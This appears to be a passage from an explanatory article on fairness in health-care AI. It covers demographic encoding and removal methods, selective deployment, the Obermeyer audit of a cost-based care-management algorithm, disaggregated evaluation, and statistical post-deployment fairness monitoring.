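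This can be reconciled with the finding of Brown and colleagues that encoding alone does not reveal unfairness. They compared models trained on different data, whereas Yang and colleagues ranked candidates trained on the same data for the same task. Within a single training set, Brown and colleagues also found that less age encoding went with less unfairness, except where the data were balanced or where, as with acne, the unfairness may have had another cause. Encoding can therefore help a developer choose between candidates, but it cannot show that the chosen one is fair. Yang and colleagues add that removing all demographic information would be undesirable where an attribute directly affects disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

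Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that such methods cannot be both effective and harmless when source and target have the same distribution. Removal is effective if it takes out demographic information that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if it discards nothing useful for prediction at the target. An ideally trained model encodes demographic information only if it helps to predict the label beyond what the signs of disease already reveal. If the two distributions are identical, that information is useful at the target too, so removing it cannot be harmless. On a random split of the source data, the usual way to test a model, removal can therefore at best leave predictive performance unchanged. It may still narrow the gaps between groups, as Yang and colleagues found.

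Jones and colleagues found that removal improved performance under distribution shift only in some cases. They planted biases in one group's training data across five medical image datasets and tested on the unaltered data. Removal raised that group's accuracy when the bias changed how the disease looked and the group was easy to identify from the image. It helped little when the bias affected disease rates or labels. When the group was hard to identify, removal substantially lowered accuracy for everyone.

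Two papers from September 2026 differ over what a developer should hold constant. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show that removing demographic information can create bias. If a model's features have the same distribution in every group, so do its outputs, which means it predicts disease at the same rate in each group (demographic parity). When two groups have different disease rates, their error rates must then add up to at least the difference between those disease rates. At Hospital A, where 10% of younger and 30% of older patients have cancer, the two error rates must total at least 20 percentage points, and all the errors may fall on one group.

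Parikh and colleagues prefer a weaker requirement, that the features have the same distribution in every group among patients with the same label. This gives equalized odds, even if disease rates within groups change. They tested both approaches on Dutch census data after widening the difference in outcome rates between groups. Full removal raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31, while the weaker version lowered it to 0.03. However, the weaker version can hide real differences in severity between groups.

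Their chest X-ray results are less clear-cut. For fluid in the lungs, even attempting full removal halved the equalized odds gap, from 0.10 to 0.05, although the gap in precision doubled. The features still contained some information about the patient's sex, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes with these methods also came from incomplete removal. That would fit the results of Yang and colleagues, since reducing excessive encoding may help even if eliminating it does harm.

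Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, instead seek guarantees that hold for a range of group mixes. If a model flags a share r₀ of one group and r₁ of another, and the second group makes up a proportion π of the population, the overall share flagged is r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀). Plotted against π, this is a line whose slope, r₁ − r₀, is the demographic parity gap. Their method combines models trained on differently weighted data to keep the line flat and close to a chosen level. They trained it on census data from California and tested it in 11 other states, where the share it flagged stayed closer to the chosen level than the shares flagged by competing methods. That share still varied, because the states differed in more than their group mix.

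A steady rate of positive predictions is a questionable goal for diagnosis, because a good model should flag more people in a hospital whose patients are older and more often ill. Taturyan and colleagues also offer a version that keeps the true positive rate steady, which avoids this objection. This version assumes that patients with the same label and group look the same in the model's input data everywhere, so it would not cover a new camera or the differences in history and treatment between the intensive care units.

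## How should health AI be audited and monitored once it is in use?

Repairs made on source data can fail or backfire at the target, so Schrouff and colleagues end their paper by looking beyond algorithms. They adapt five remedies from a review of ethical machine learning in health care by Irene Chen and colleagues, one for each stage of a model's life:

1. Choose tasks where an unfair model would do less harm, or where clinical or policy safeguards would limit the damage.
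2. Collect data early from the places where hospitals are likely to use the model.
3. Predict an intermediate outcome for which unfairness matters less. A model might outline a lesion in an image, for example, and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.
4. Choose a training method whose assumptions fit the shift that the early data reveal.
5. At deployment, first run the model without letting it affect care, retrain it for the site if necessary, and then keep monitoring its fairness.

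The trial run in the fifth remedy is often called a silent trial. The model scores real patients as they arrive, clinicians do not see the scores, and researchers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. This tests the model on the hospital's own patients, cameras and records. It also prevents the scores from affecting the outcomes used to judge the model. Once clinicians act on a model's output, a patient who is flagged, gets extra care and avoids a crisis looks like a false alarm. But a silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the model. Schrouff lists "selective compliance", where people follow some of a model's recommendations and not others, as a source of bias in deployment.

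Early data from the target site matter because testing which arrows leave S requires data from both settings. Even data without diagnoses can help. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's error at the target site from unlabelled data there and data from the source hospital, where outcomes are known only for patients doctors chose to test. They weight each labelled source patient by how much more common such patients are at the target site and by how rarely doctors tested them.

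Suppose that half of Hospital A's patients and three quarters of Hospital B's are older, and that Hospital A's doctors biopsied half of the older patients' moles but only a quarter of the younger patients'. Each biopsied older patient then counts 1.5 × 2 = 3 times, and each younger one 0.5 × 4 = 2 times. On intensive care records, this weighting tracked the true error more closely than methods that correct only for differences in patient mix or only for selective testing.

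The estimate assumes that the same inputs carry the same risk at both hospitals. In the mole example, this assumption fails if cancer becomes more common among patients of the same age. Ulichney and Coston note that the data their method uses don't allow a direct test of the assumption, so a team still needs some labelled cases from the target hospital.

### Delaying a model or deploying it for some patients

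If early data show that a model works well for some groups but not others, a hospital has to decide whether to delay it or deploy it only for some groups. Schrouff raises this question in her slides and cites *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024), which defends selective deployment in some cases. Its first example is a University of Cambridge model that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The model's developers used data from almost a million women and left men out. Only one man has breast cancer for every 100 women who do, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that data on women are a poor guide to men. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that waiting for data on men would have denied many women a benefit without helping any man, while including men could have led to harmful advice.

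Melanoma is a harder case because dark-skinned patients, unlike men with breast cancer, have suffered historic injustice in medicine. That may be one reason data on them are scarce. Google released its DermAssist app in Europe in 2021 for all skin tones, but only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model, and 1 of the 4,146 used to validate it, came from people with the darkest skin type. Schrouff and colleagues drew their American skin cases from the dataset behind that model.

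Vandersluis and Savulescu do not claim to know whether the app harmed anyone. If it raised more false alarms for dark-skinned patients but also got more of them treated, they would offer it to everyone, along with accurate error rates for each group. If it did these patients more harm than good, they see a strong argument for restricting it to light-skinned patients. They think any exclusion should be openly explained and come with extra services for the excluded group and an urgent effort to collect the missing data.

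The argument for selective deployment depends on knowing which groups a model serves well, and results from the source population may not hold where the model is used. A developer who used the American results to choose groups for the skin model would have included people over 65 in Colombia, the adults it served worst there. Selective deployment therefore needs data from the target population as much as full deployment does. The claim that excluded patients are no worse off also assumes that their existing care doesn't suffer as a clinic reorganises around the model.

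### Auditing against the wrong label

An auditor using local data will miss a problem if they check the model against a faulty label. The main case in Schrouff's slides is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

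The algorithm's manufacturer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs without using race. The manufacturer reasonably assumed that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues give barriers such as transport and work, and lower trust in the health system, as likely reasons for the lower costs.

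Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed this bias. Among patients with the median score, average costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so the score corresponded to similar costs in both groups. Checking for demographic parity would have been even more misleading, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those identified automatically, which could look like favouritism towards them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by using separate measures of health from diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those identified to 46.5%.

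They also trained new models on the hospital's data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Human review did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

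A causal graph can reveal such a fault if it includes the right variables. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus use this case to argue that a modeller must spell out how unrecorded access to care affects costs. The shift test of Schrouff and colleagues would probably have missed the problem, because it looks for differences between settings. If costs understate Black patients' needs equally at two hospitals, there may be no shift to detect, and a fairness score based on costs can transfer perfectly from one hospital to the other even though it is wrong at both.

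### When the best possible model performs unequally

Even when the label is sound, a performance gap between groups can be hard to interpret. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Stephen Pfohl and colleagues challenge the usual reading of disaggregated evaluation, which reports a model's performance separately for each group. Five of Schrouff's 2022 co-authors worked on the paper, though she did not. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model can be as accurate as the available data allow for every group and still perform better for some groups than for others.

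In an invented example, a blood test comes back either clear or borderline. In each of two patient groups, 10% of people with a clear result and 60% of people with a borderline result have the disease. The most accurate model predicts disease only after a borderline result, so it is right for 90% of clear results and 60% of borderline ones. The groups differ only in the share of results that are borderline, which is 20% in group A and 50% in group B.

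| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84 | 75 |
| True positive rate | 60 | 86 |
| False positive rate | 10 | 31 |

An auditor would find large gaps on all three measures, which are given as percentages. But nobody can raise group B's accuracy using this test alone, so a developer could equalise accuracy only by making predictions for group A worse.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to distinguish such gaps from others. The auditor picks a variable that might explain the gap, reweights the whole population so that the variable has the same distribution as in group B, and compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance in group B. Here, reweighting everyone so that half the results are borderline brings overall accuracy to 75%, the same as group B's, so the mix of test results explains the gap.

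The right variable to control for depends on the causal graph. Controlling for the inputs works when groups differ only in their inputs, as here. Controlling for the label works when only disease rates differ and the model is not given the patient's group. If the disease looks different in different groups, neither works, and controlling for the model's risk score works only if the score is already the best possible for each group. On American census data, the inputs explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting income than for one predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

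This supports Schrouff's view that fairness scores need a causal graph, but it also makes the accuracy gap weaker evidence that the model is faulty. Some of the gap in Colombia could have arisen because older patients there had conditions that are harder to tell apart in photographs. The model would still have served those patients badly, but better information, such as a biopsy, would have helped them more than retraining the model.

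The weighted evaluation can also make a bad model look fair. If developers had too few patients from group B to learn what a borderline result means, their model might make poor predictions from such results in both groups. This would hurt group B more because it has more borderline results, but the weighted comparison would still show no unexplained gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend using their method alongside ordinary group results.

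Selection bias is a more basic obstacle. Suppose that 100 people in each group have the same test result and 30 of them are ill, but half of the ill people in group B never reach the hospital. The hospital's records then show 15 ill people out of 85 in group B, or 18%, compared with 30% in group A. An auditor who ran an independence test on these records would wrongly conclude that group affects risk among people with the same result. A model that predicted 18% for group B would look well calibrated in the records, even though the group's true risk is 30%.

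Pfohl and colleagues show that a model fitted well to each group still fits when selection into the data depends only on the inputs or only on the group. It may not fit when selection depends on the outcome together with either, and no one can tell from the recorded data alone which kind of selection took place. The same problem affects comparisons between hospitals, because a difference in who seeks care can look like a difference in disease. Schrouff and colleagues leave sampling bias and missing data to future work.

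### Detecting change after deployment

A model that passes its first audit can still become unfair as patients, equipment or medical practice change. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that current monitoring is too sporadic and should consist of formal tests with known error rates. Their scheme first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ chosen in advance, where M₀ and M₁ are performance before and after deployment:

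H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already encourages something similar. According to Dolin and colleagues, its guidelines for medical software emphasise continued evaluation, including prospective, statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. But a 2024 review found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA.

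A test of average performance can miss harm to one group. In the mole example, the new camera lowers overall accuracy from 88% to 83.5% if half the patients are older. A test that tolerates a 5-point drop would not raise an alarm, although the model now misses half of the older patients' cancers instead of a fifth. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a test for whether correct and incorrect predictions are distributed differently across patients, even when the average is steady. They treat finding the affected subgroup as an open problem and leave causal analysis to future work. Their tests could show that a hospital's images had changed, but not whether the cause was an older population or the camera. Schrouff and colleagues designed their test to separate such causes, so a hospital could use it to investigate an alarm.

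Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, monitor fairness directly. They compute the equalized odds gap in successive batches of 1,200 patients, here as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and feed it into a running total known as a CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − μ₀ − κ)

Sₜ is the gap in the latest batch, μ₀ is its normal level, and κ is a small allowance for noise. One slightly bad batch has little effect, but several in a row push the total over the alarm threshold. The test used synthetic data for 16 diseases in three simulated cohorts, for a total of 48 runs. From the twentieth batch on, the model missed more cases among patients who had Medicaid or no insurance. The thresholds in the table are multiples of the gap's normal standard deviation.

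| Alarm threshold | Shifts detected, of 48 | Average delay, in batches | False alarms | Batches per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

At the middle setting, the model scored about 3,000 patients between the shift and the alarm. The averages leave out shifts the monitor never detected, so they understate the downside of a high threshold.

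All 27 false alarms at that setting came from one cohort, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. The threshold rises with the noise in a cohort's early data, so the noisiest cohort had the least sensitive monitor. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not suit another. They do not recommend a default setting and advise hospitals to calibrate the alarm on their own data.

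### Small groups, late labels and missing attributes

These results depend on having enough patients in each group. Roy and colleagues calculate that 8,000 patients per group give a 73% chance of detecting an equalized odds gap of 5 points, while 500 give only a 9% chance. The median group in their data had 308 patients. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points but was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases, because the smallest age group had about 30 positive cases, too few to reliably detect a gap below 33 points. They propose printing the smallest detectable gap next to every result, so that readers don't take a non-significant gap in a small sample as evidence that the model is fair. A similar calculation for the 131 Colombian patients with the darkest skin, assuming accuracy of about 75%, gives a smallest detectable accuracy gap of roughly 11 points, even when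 they are compared with a much larger group.

Labels also arrive late. A hospital cannot score a prediction of 30-day readmission until a month after discharge, which adds to the delays in the table. Dolin and colleagues suggest having experts label the most informative cases first, or using substitutes such as billing codes, laboratory results or earlier outcomes. The care-management algorithm shows that substitutes can be biased. If billing codes capture illness less completely in one group, the monitor will have the same bias, so a hospital should check any substitute against real outcomes in each group before relying on it.

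The sensitive attribute is missing or poorly coded in many records, and even when it is complete, it may mean different things in different places. In the dermatology study, clinicians recorded most patients' sex in the American data, while the Colombian patients reported their own. Auditing only patients with a recorded attribute can also introduce selection bias if people who leave the field blank differ in their health or access to care.

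Explaining a gap automatically is even riskier. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to determine whether a gap comes from the model's reliance on misleading inputs or from unreliable labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases, where they told it which inputs to examine. When they told it to examine the wrong inputs, it identified none of the 48 model faults and reported no material disparity in 36 of them. An investigator who leaves an important variable out of a causal graph could be misled in the same way, with no sign of the error in the output.

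### Several attributes and language models

Schrouff acknowledges in her slides that research on fairness mostly concerns supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and simplified settings with one sensitive attribute, and that it is hard to scale where data or metadata are missing. Combining attributes makes the shortage of data worse. Roy and colleagues found their largest gap, 70 points, between combinations of race and insurance. They did not test this gap for significance, and the smallest of these groups averaged three positive cases.

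The slides list bias in large language models, in systems that retrieve documents before answering, and in agents as research directions. Dolin and colleagues leave generative models out of their framework because monitoring is still unsolved even for predictive models. They expect further difficulties with generative models because prompts change, the same question can produce different answers, and the models produce made-up information. The conditions for fairness transfer would also be hard to apply, since they assume a defined set of inputs, a known attribute and, for equalized odds, a correct label. There may be no single correct way to answer a patient's question in writing, and the system may not have the patient's age or race. Schrouff suggests that fairness research can still contribute its metrics and its practice of comparing distributions rather than single instances. For a medical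 chatbot, that could mean comparing how often it advises urgent care for patients from different groups who describe the same symptoms.
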